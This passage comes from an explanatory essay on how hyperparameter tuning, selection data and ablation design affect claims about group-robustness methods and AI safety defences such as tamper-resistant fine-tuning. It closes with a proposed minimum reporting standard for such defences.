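In Waterbirds, a common test, a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background usually matches the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) found that ordinary training reached 97.3 per cent average accuracy but only 72.6 per cent on waterbirds on land. This group is so small that, if test images come in the same proportions, a model can get every waterbird on land wrong and lose only about one point of average accuracy.

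Their own method, JTT, trains two models. The first trains in the ordinary way for T epochs, and the developer collects the training examples that it gets wrong. These tend to come from the neglected groups, because a briefly trained model relies on easy cues such as the background. The second model then trains with extra weight on those examples:

loss = λ × (total loss on the examples the first model got wrong) + (total loss on all other examples)

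JTT adds two hyperparameters, T and λ, and needs no group labels for training. On Waterbirds, it worked well with T between 40 and 60 epochs and worse outside that range. But Liu and colleagues used group labels on a separate validation set to choose the configuration. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the results were much worse. The same was true for CVaR DRO and Learning from Failure, two other methods that train without group labels.

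| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds, tuned on average | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

The task in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. Ordinary training, tuned on the worst group, scored 72.6 per cent on Waterbirds and 47.2 per cent on CelebA. All three specialised methods scored lower on both datasets when tuned on average accuracy.

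This is partly because the methods give up some average accuracy to help the worst group. JTT's average on Waterbirds was 93.3 per cent, four points below ordinary training. JTT with λ = 1 is the same as ordinary training, so choosing settings by average accuracy favours those that weaken the method. Choosing this way also led to longer training and weaker regularisation (measures such as weight decay that discourage memorising the training data).

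Choosing JTT's settings well took surprisingly few labels. On Waterbirds, JTT still reached 86.9 per cent when Liu and colleagues cut the validation set to 119 images, but fell to 76.0 when they halved it again. On CelebA, 993 images were enough. Labelling a thousand photographs takes little work, but the developer first has to know that blond men are the group to label. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether a method can succeed with the wrong groups or with none.

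### Balancing the data

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) makes perhaps the best case for simplicity in this field. It tests four ways of balancing the training data, which either subsample or reweight it, by class or by group. Subsampling discards examples until every class or group is as small as the smallest. Reweighting keeps all the examples but draws those from small classes or groups more often. None of these methods adds a hyperparameter to the four of ordinary training: learning rate, weight decay, batch size and stopping epoch.

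They compared these methods with ordinary training, JTT and Group DRO, which puts more weight on whichever group currently has the highest loss. They tried 50 random configurations of each method on each dataset and ran each configuration five times. The table shows averages over two image and two text datasets. The last column subtracts the loss they reported when choosing by average accuracy.

| Method | Hyperparameters tuned | Group labels for training? | Worst-group accuracy, chosen with group labels (%) | Worst-group accuracy, chosen by average accuracy (%) |
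|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4 | No | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| JTT | 6 | No | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Class reweighting | 4 | No | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Class subsampling | 4 | No | 69.6 | 45.2 |
| Group reweighting | 4 | Yes | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Group subsampling | 4 | Yes | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 5 | Yes | 80.5 | 65.6 |

When group labels were used to choose the final model, group subsampling came within two points of Group DRO and took 5 minutes per epoch instead of 39. It also depended least on tuning. When Idrissi and colleagues fixed weight decay at its lowest value and disabled early stopping, group subsampling lost 1.5 points, while the other methods lost between 6.5 and 12. Balancing worked well with one main exception, MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs on which Group DRO beat every other method by more than eight points.

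The number of hyperparameters is a poor guide to how much worst-group accuracy a method loses without group labels for selection (last column). Class subsampling has four hyperparameters and loses 24.4 points, more than JTT, which has six. Group subsampling loses the least, but it needs a group label for every training example. Among the methods that train without such labels, class reweighting did best on both measures. A developer who does not know the groups could still use it, but its worst-group accuracy would drop by 13 points and the developer could not measure the drop.

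These results also suggest that tuning the ordinary settings matters. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, JTT beat ordinary training on Waterbirds by 14 points. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, the two are level, at 85.6 and 85.5 per cent, and ordinary training is slightly ahead on CelebA. Ordinary training improved by 13 points on Waterbirds and 32 on CelebA between the two papers, presumably because Idrissi and colleagues tuned it more widely. JTT may have done slightly worse because it had the same 50 trials to tune more hyperparameters, but that can't explain why ordinary training improved so much.

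On tabular data, such as census records, simple methods can need even less information. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) tested more than 340,000 configurations of 17 types of model on eight datasets. Ensembles of decision trees without a special robustness mechanism matched or beat the specialised methods on the worst group. They were also less sensitive to their hyperparameters, and their worst-group accuracy depended less on which score the researchers used to choose a configuration, so a developer who chose by overall accuracy would lose less worst-group accuracy. The methods designed for robustness used neural networks, which often do poorly on tabular data, so their results may reflect the type of model more than the number of settings. However, the three methods designed for fairness were built on tree ensembles and did no better on the worst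 group than plain ones, apart from one lead that was not statistically significant.

### Selecting with few or no group labels

A developer without group labels can instead choose a configuration by worst-class accuracy, which needs only the class labels already used for training. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) takes this approach. It works best when the neglected group makes up much of its class, but in CelebA, blond men are only 5.7 per cent of the blond people in the training data. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a model trained in the ordinary way recognised 89.1 per cent of blond women and 47.2 per cent of blond men. In those proportions, its accuracy on all blond people would be about 87 per cent. That is a better indication of the problem than the overall average of 95.6 per cent, but it is still about 40 points higher than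 the accuracy for blond men.

Tuning on a small number of group labels can also mislead. If the smallest group has 20 validation examples and the true accuracy is 80 per cent, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 9 points, so a search over many configurations could easily pick one that scored well by chance. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) compares tuning on the worst group's loss with tuning on the total loss. Tuning on the worst group helped that group with 26,000 training examples per run, but with 260 it was unreliable and sometimes left the group with a higher loss than tuning on the total did.

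*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes an extreme case, the image dataset Follicles. Even with correct labels for the misleading feature, validation accuracy did not reliably predict test accuracy. With labels from SpRAy, an automatic method for finding misleading features, the two were no longer related, and choosing a configuration by validation score was little better than choosing at random. Group DRO and DFR, which retrains only a network's last layer on balanced data, performed better. The study attributes this to their simpler hyperparameter spaces, which supports the earlier argument that fewer choices leave less room for overfitting. However, these methods also need group labels.

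Using group labels for selection also can't help if a method never produces a good candidate. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) includes a method that emphasises high-loss examples but ignores groups. The study tried 21 strengths and chose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. On test data, average accuracy was 89.9 per cent, but worst-group accuracy was only 18.5 per cent. The study chose the stopping epoch by average loss, which may have contributed to the poor result.

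In *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) try to replace the search altogether. Group DRO has a robustness parameter, η, that controls how far the weights on the groups may move from equal. Their method adjusts η during training to reduce the highest loss of any group in the validation data. They say it needs minimal tuning. It removes a grid search, but it requires validation data with group labels. The version for training data without group labels still uses a labelled sample of 3 to 15 per cent of the validation data.

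Learning η also seems to account for little of the improvement. The table shows worst-group accuracy for this version on three datasets that the researchers altered to make the test groups differ from the training groups. PG-DRO is an earlier method that also predicts each example's group.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Coloured digits | CelebA | Online comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG-DRO | 64.3 | 66.7 | 16.1 |
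| New method, η fixed at 1 | 71.0 | 73.3 | 68.0 |
| New method, η learned | 71.7 | 76.7 | 68.2 |

Fixing η at 1 gives most of the gain over PG-DRO, and learning η adds little compared with the variation between runs. The improvement more likely comes from how the method uses the validation data. Most methods use those data only to help choose a few settings, but this one also trains the main body of the network on them.

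### Could the defender have made this choice?

In most of these cases, we can ask whether a defender who has not seen the attack or the affected group could have chosen this configuration. If not, the defence also needs the selection data, even if the method has no hyperparameters of its own.

The weight decay of 0.0005 is justified for attacks like PGD-10, because a defender can generate those without waiting for a real attacker. Zimmer and Karame's compromise is harder to justify for a new attack, because they scored all 100 configurations on the same two attacks they reported. SIRL has a similar problem, because its designers chose the stopping point by watching jailbreak results. Tuning JTT is justified if the developer already knows which groups are at risk. For example, a hospital may know that its scanners differ and can label a few hundred images by scanner. The tuning is not justified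 if the developer is relying on JTT to protect groups that nobody has thought of.

Within a single paper, the validation data can include the change made to the test data for one dataset but not for another. In the altered CelebA, blond men wear glasses in the test images but not in the training or validation images. Shen and colleagues could therefore see the affected group during selection, but not the change it would undergo. In the coloured digits, they rotated the minority group by 90 degrees in both the validation and test images, so the method could learn from the change it would face. When group labels were available throughout, their method improved on Group DRO by 24 points on CelebA and 3 on the digits. The CelebA result is better evidence that the method protects against an unforeseen change.

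A team can also bring in information through the range of values it decides to search. For JTT's first stage, Idrissi and colleagues tried 40, 50 and 60 epochs on Waterbirds, but 1, 5 and 10 on CelebA and 1 or 2 on MultiNLI. The Waterbirds range matches the one Liu and colleagues had found effective when they measured worst-group accuracy. A developer with a new dataset would not know whether to start at 1 epoch or at 40, and without group labels would have no reliable way to find out.

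## How an ablation of a defence should be designed and reported

Many defences combine several parts. Designers usually justify each part by showing that the score falls when they remove only that part. This method goes wrong when two parts do much the same job. Suppose a defence has parts A and B, and a team scores four versions of it for safety on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | Safety score |
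|---|---|
| Both parts | 0.90 |
| A only | 0.87 |
| B only | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.40 |

Removing both A and B lowers performance by 0.50, but removing only A lowers it by 0.02 and removing only B by 0.03. Either part can provide nearly all of the benefit when the other is missing, so a table of single removals would make both look unimportant.

Starting from nothing and adding the parts one at a time doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the order. If the team adds A first, A raises the score by 0.47 and B by 0.03. If it adds B first, B raises the score by 0.48 and A by 0.02. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players, averages each part's contribution over both orders:

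Shapley value of A = (0.47 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.245

Shapley value of B = (0.48 + 0.03) / 2 = 0.255

The two values add up to the full gain of 0.50. They divide the credit fairly, but they don't reveal the overlap, since two independent parts that each added 0.25 would get almost the same values. To detect overlap, the team can calculate the interaction:

interaction = both − A only − B only + neither = 0.90 − 0.87 − 0.88 + 0.40 = −0.45

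If the interaction is zero, each part adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. A negative interaction means the parts overlap, and a positive one means they work better together. If the model scored 0.40 with neither part, 0.40 with either part alone and 0.90 with both, the interaction would be +0.50. Removing either part would then lower the score by 0.50, so the two losses would add up to twice the defence's total gain.

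A developer who sees an interaction of −0.45 might drop one part to save computation, which is risky if the team used the same attack on all four versions. If the team instead searched for new attacks on each version, the scores might be 0.85 with both parts, 0.55 with only A, 0.60 with only B and 0.30 with neither. The interaction would then be zero, and removing A would lower the score by 0.25. Two parts that look redundant against one attack may both be necessary, because other attacks may get past only one of them.

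### Testing combinations of settings

The same reasoning applies to numerical settings. *HyperSHAP* describes an ablation that compares a configuration of interest, such as a tuned one, with a reference, such as the default. Earlier methods moved from one to the other by switching a single hyperparameter at a time. The newer method tries every subset:

v(S) = score when the settings in subset S have their tuned values and all others have their reference values

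The Shapley values and interactions then follow from these scores, as in the two-part example.

One of its experiments found a real case of overlap. A search program had tuned a language model, and in the ablation the initial learning rate accounted for most of the improvement. A second analysis, which measured how much the model could gain from tuning each hyperparameter, found that the optimiser's momentum was just as important as the learning rate and that the two interacted negatively. The search had happened to change the learning rate, but it could have achieved a similar improvement by changing the momentum instead. Someone who saw only the ablation might have concluded that momentum hardly mattered.

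The reference strongly affects the result. In the invented example, A is worth 0.245 if the reference has neither part, but only 0.02 if the reference includes B. "Off" is an obvious reference for a part that the team can switch off, but a learning rate has no such value, so the team has to say which reference it used. It could also average the results over many references.

Testing every subset soon becomes impractical. Four parts have 16 combinations, but the twelve hyperparameters in the TAMPERBENCH sweep of Booster would have 4,096, even with only a default and a tuned value for each. *HyperSHAP* suggests that testing small groups may be enough. Although many interactions involved large groups of hyperparameters, the effects of single hyperparameters and groups of two or three reproduced the scores almost exactly. Its benchmarks cover ordinary machine learning, so this may not be true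 of defences under attack. If it is roughly true, a team whose defence has six parts could test the full defence, every single removal and every removal of a pair. These 22 versions, instead of 64, would reveal the overlap between A and B, but not a case where any one of three parts can compensate for the loss of the other two.

A team can also fit a statistical model to the results of an earlier search and use its predictions in place of new runs, but this needs a lot of data. *HyperSHAP* examined a search of about 6,000 evaluations and found that the search program's internal model identified the most important hyperparameters early but needed far more evaluations to get the interactions right. A team with 30 trials will probably learn little about interactions this way.

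In any of these designs, the team should also retune nuisance hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, for each version. It needs more runs to measure an interaction than a single score with the same precision, because an interaction combines four scores. If those scores are independent and each has a standard error of 0.03, the interaction's standard error is 0.06. The interaction of −0.45 in the example would still be clearly different from zero, but one of −0.05 would not.

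### What current rules require

The main machine learning conferences already ask authors some questions about tuning. Their checklists overlap, but each omits something that another includes. The table compares the current checklist of NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest of these conferences, with those of AAAI (2025), a general artificial intelligence conference, and ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main language processing conferences.

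| | NeurIPS | AAAI | ACL Rolling Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values tried | No explicit question | Number and range for each hyperparameter | Results of the search, including trials that failed or stopped early |
| Choice of final values | How the authors chose them | Selection criterion | Selection method and the dataset used |
| Repeated runs | Error bars or similar, and which sources of variation they cover | Number of runs behind each result, and a measure of variation | Whether a result is a single run, an average or a maximum |
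| Computation | Each run and the total, and whether the project used more than the paper reports | Hardware and software | Total for all experiments, not just the final runs |

AAAI has the clearest question about hyperparameter ranges, and IJCAI, another general conference, uses almost identical wording. ACL's 2021 *Reproducibility Checklist* required the bounds of each hyperparameter and the exact number of training and evaluation runs. The current ACL wording no longer mentions bounds, although authors who publish their whole search will normally reveal them.

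NeurIPS rejects papers submitted without the checklist, but generally doesn't reject them for answering "No" to a question. Authors can, for example, explain that error bars would have required too much computation. ACL Rolling Review has a similar policy. This flexibility is reasonable for a conference that covers everything from theory to very large models, but it also lets a paper satisfy the rules while giving little evidence for a claim of minimal tuning.

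None of the three checklists covers whether rival methods received as much tuning as the new one. Eimer and colleagues address this in their December 2025 guidelines for COSEAL, a research network on choosing and configuring algorithms. They recommend giving every method the same tuning budget and using search ranges that include the existing defaults and are wide enough to contain the best values. They also recommend studying both what each component contributes and how components interact, and testing the final configuration on problems not used for tuning.

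Eimer and colleagues recommend keeping the hardware and software constant but varying seeds and other random choices as much as the budget allows. Many researchers instead fix the random seed so that others can reproduce the exact numbers. A result from one fixed seed may be repeatable and still be unusual, as RepNoise's was with seed 42.

The guidelines are for research on algorithms in general and the three checklists are for papers of every kind, so it's not surprising that the checklists don't mention searching for a new attack after each change to a defence. A team could answer "yes" to every question and still have tested all its configurations against one weak attack.

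### What papers disclose, and whether safety scores repeat

Researchers often leave out the information required by these rules. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (Mukhtar, Jannach and Wotawa, 2024) reviewed 56 papers from leading software engineering conferences between 2019 and 2022 that use neural networks to predict which parts of a program contain bugs. Of these papers, 41 discussed tuning the new model, but only 14 gave the ranges searched and only 4 gave the best values found.

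The papers disclosed even less about the methods they compared against. In 78 per cent of them, the authors did not say how they had tuned these baselines. For the baselines, 94 per cent gave no search ranges and none reported the best values. Some authors said they had run a grid search but released code with only fixed values, which Mukhtar and colleagues point out could be the last ones tried. Only about one in seven working code repositories included the tuning code.

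Mukhtar and colleagues couldn't tell whether the authors had tuned their baselines without reporting it or had never tuned them. They suspect that some tuned only their own model, since tuning several others can take weeks and people would normally mention that much work. Their figures come from a different field and from papers several years old, so the rate for defences may be better or worse. Similar omissions do occur in defence research, though. Atil and colleagues, for example, did not report the target layer they used for Adaptive RMU.

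Even if a paper reports every setting, someone who repeats the experiment may still get a different safety score. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on two sets of harmless instructions. They repeated each run with five random seeds, saved the model after each of five epochs, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each saved version fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the same model, data and settings gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

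The experiment involved no attack or defence, so a team that tested a useless defence with the luckier seed and the undefended model with the other could have reported a nine-point improvement. The scores also varied when Fraser and colleagues tested the same model several times, because they let it choose its words partly at random. This variation was generally larger after fine-tuning than before. With more randomness, the Llama model's answers were more harmful on average, but the ranges for different seeds overlapped so much that a study with one seed could have found the opposite.

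Fraser and colleagues used only small models and five seeds per setting, and 0.09 was the largest gap they found, not a typical one. Still, many published differences between defences are smaller than 0.09.

### A minimum report for a defence

The following list is a synthesis of these rules and of the problems that other researchers found when they retested defences. It is not an existing standard. A team that claims its defence needs little tuning would report at least:

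1. Every choice it held fixed, with the value and where it came from. An inherited setting can matter more than the choice of method, as weight decay did in adversarial training.
2. The range it tried for each hyperparameter and the reason for that range. Readers need to know how far the default is from a value at which the defence fails.
3. The tuning budget for its own method and for each rival, including abandoned trials. With this information, readers can judge how much of a lead might come from extra tuning, and can sometimes estimate the expected best score for a smaller budget.
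4. The data and the rule it used to select the configuration. A developer without those jailbreaks or group labels could not make the same choice.
5. The result of a new attack search for each configuration it considers acceptable. A configuration can do well against a fixed attack because the attack suits it badly.
6. The worst result over seeds as well as the mean, with the number of seeds. The team should vary the defender's seeds and the attacker's separately, because a developer controls only the first.
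7. Utility beside safety, for the same models. Otherwise a defence can score well by making the model useless.
8. The result of applying the frozen configuration to a model and a dataset that the team did not use in development. The team may have adjusted even a single shared configuration until it suited the models at hand.

A benchmark by Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, shows why the seventh item matters. They fine-tune each model on harmful data for 500 steps and test it every 100 steps. At each test they calculate

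score = safety × capability

where safety is the share of WMDP biosecurity questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. They then combine the scores over the whole attack, so that a model that resists for 400 steps does better than one that fails after 50.

TAR had a safety figure of 0.917 over the attack but a capability figure of only 0.144. Its combined score was the lowest of the eleven models tested, most of which had no such defence. A model that guessed on four-option questions would get three-quarters of them wrong, for a safety figure of 0.75, so 0.917 is suspiciously high. The TAR model probably often failed to answer in the required form, as Hossain and colleagues had found in their own test, and someone who looked at safety alone would have counted those failures as protection.

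Multiplying the two figures prevents this mistake but hides the trade-off. A model with safety 0.9 and capability 0.4 gets the same score as one with 0.6 for both, though most developers would prefer one to the other. Small differences in the combined score are also hard to interpret. In Dahlgren and Muhamed's tests, another defence, latent adversarial training, scored 0.321 and an undefended model scored 0.316, but each test had only 100 questions and the undefended model was a newer version of Llama. It's safer to report safety and capability separately, with any combined score as an extra.

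The table below shows a completed minimum report for an invented defence with two hyperparameters, a loss weight α and a target layer. The team developed the defence on model 1 without using model 2.

| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Fixed choices | Learning rate 0.00002, 200 steps, batch size 16, Wikipedia as ordinary text (all copied from an earlier method) |
| Ranges and reasons | α = 1, 10, 100, 1,000: general knowledge collapses at 1, protection disappears at 1,000. Layers at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the model's depth: protection is weakest at three-quarters |
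| Budget | 12 configurations × 3 seeds = 36 training runs, plus 14 abandoned runs. Same budget for the rival defence |
| Selection | 200 harmful prompts and 500 general questions, none of them in the test. Lowest harmfulness among configurations that lose at most 2 points of accuracy |
| Attack search | One fixed attack rejects 8 configurations. 20 attacks on each model from the other 4. Strongest attack repeated with 5 seeds on the 3 models with the chosen configuration |
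| Harmful answers, model 1 | Mean 14%, worst 38% (no defence: mean 78%) |
| General accuracy, model 1 | Mean 60%, worst 59% (no defence: 62%) |
| Model 2 and new harmful data, frozen configuration | Harmful answers: mean 27%, worst 61%. Accuracy: mean 58%, worst 55% |
| Model 2 and new harmful data, tuned separately | Harmful answers: mean 16%, worst 40%. Accuracy: mean 63%, worst 62% |

A conventional results table might include only the 14 and the 60 per cent, and omit the rows that give a developer good reason to be careful. An attacker who repeats the attack on model 1 can get harmful answers to 38 per cent of requests. On model 2, the rate of harmful answers is on average 11 points higher with the frozen configuration than with separate tuning, and accuracy is 5 points lower. The defence seems to work on model 2, but a developer would have to tune it first.

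Even this report could miss a common failure. If one training seed in five produces a weak defence, three seeds will all produce strong ones about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The team would need 14 seeds for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, so the number of seeds has to appear next to the worst result.

### Can large-scale projects afford this?

The attack search takes by far the most machine time. The sample report needs 36 runs of the fixed attack, 240 runs to search for stronger attacks and 15 repeats, or 291 runs in total on model 1. The larger RepNoise attack took 26 minutes on average, and at that rate the 291 runs would take a little over five days on one machine. Searching for 20 attacks on all 36 defended models would take about 13 days, so rejecting bad configurations early saves more than half the time. Tuning separately on model 2 would take roughly another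 five days.

A small research group could manage that for a model with a few billion weights. But if each run took a full day, as it might for a much larger model, the 291 runs would take more than nine months of machine time. The objection is therefore serious for the models that matter most.

The first four items take little extra work at any scale, because they only record what the team has already done. Eimer and colleagues advise researchers to log everything of interest from the start, since repeating an experiment to recover a missing measurement takes much more. The team could also run the full sweep on a small model from the same family and test only a few configurations on the large one. This is a compromise, because settings often don't carry over between models, so the team should say which results came from which model.

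When a team doesn't have the resources for even that, it can make a smaller claim that requires no sweep, such as "This configuration worked on this model against these attacks". Limited resources are a good reason to skip a sweep, but they don't justify claiming that the defence is insensitive to its settings.

### Do checklists change anything?

Authors in a hurry can tick "yes" to every question on a checklist, and reviewers may not check the answers. The evidence on whether checklists help is mixed. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024 for seven kinds of information, such as code, data splits, hardware and the experimental setup. The share of empirical papers that provided at least five of the seven rose from 8 to 43 per cent.

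Much of the improvement began before the conferences introduced checklists, and Coakley and colleagues attribute it to a broader movement towards open science. The table shows how fast the share of papers describing their experimental setup changed before and after each conference introduced its checklist.

| Conference | Checklist introduced | Change before (points per year) | Change after (points per year) |
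|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2019 | −0.8 | +3.1 |
| AAAI | 2021 | +3.2 | −1.4 |
| IJCAI | 2021 | +2.0 | −0.7 |
| ICML | 2023 | 0.0 | −0.8 |

Only NeurIPS improved faster afterwards. The share of its papers describing their hardware had been rising by 0.8 points a year and then rose by 11.7. Perhaps a checklist works best for facts that authors can copy into a paper in one sentence. These comparisons can't establish cause, since authors may choose conferences partly by their rules and the ICML figure covers only two years. They also measure only whether a description exists, not whether it is good enough for someone to repeat the tuning.

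One remedy is to ask authors for the information itself. They can answer "yes" to "Did you report the ranges?" without thinking, but they have to look up the numbers to fill in the sample table, and a reviewer can see at once if a row is empty. Conferences can also refuse to accept promises to release code or data later. For its 2027 conference, AAAI tells reviewers to assume that any code or data missing from the submission will never appear, and to consider reproducibility in their decision. Mukhtar and colleagues found five papers whose repository links were dead or led to empty pages, so this rule addresses a real problem.

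It would also help if the program that runs the experiments wrote the results table, as Eimer and colleagues recommend, so that authors don't have to remember every abandoned trial. Most omissions probably come from haste or poor records, and automatic logging prevents those, though a dishonest team could still delete runs.

### Ranges that make a defence look robust

A team can also fill in every row honestly and still choose ranges that make the results look insensitive to the hyperparameters. The easiest way is to test only values close to the default, as Teo and colleagues did when they varied α from 0.8 to 1.2.

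A less obvious way is to add more bad values. *HyperSHAP* gives a simple example in which a hyperparameter has one good value and m bad ones. The good value adds 1 to the score and the bad ones add nothing. If every value is equally likely, the variance of the score is

m / (m + 1)²

With one bad value the variance is 0.25, and with 19 bad values it is about 0.05. By this measure, the method seems less sensitive in the second case, although a user who picked a value at random would fail 19 times in 20. Tuning improves on a bad default by 1 in both cases.

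Requiring a reason for each range makes the first trick harder. The range should contain the default and extend in both directions until safety or utility clearly gets worse, or until it reaches a natural limit, such as 0 or 1 for a proportion. For settings like loss weights and learning rates, each step should multiply the value by, say, three or ten, because a useful value on the next model may be ten times larger.

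Publishing every configuration's score counters the second trick, because readers can then ignore the extra bad values and calculate whichever measure they prefer. The team can also report the working range, as the lowest and highest values between which every tested configuration met the limits on harmfulness and lost utility. For example, Shen and colleagues' results for β support a working range from 0.0005 to 0.005 on the model they tested. Testing values outside that range wouldn't widen it, and testing more values inside it could only confirm it or reveal a gap.
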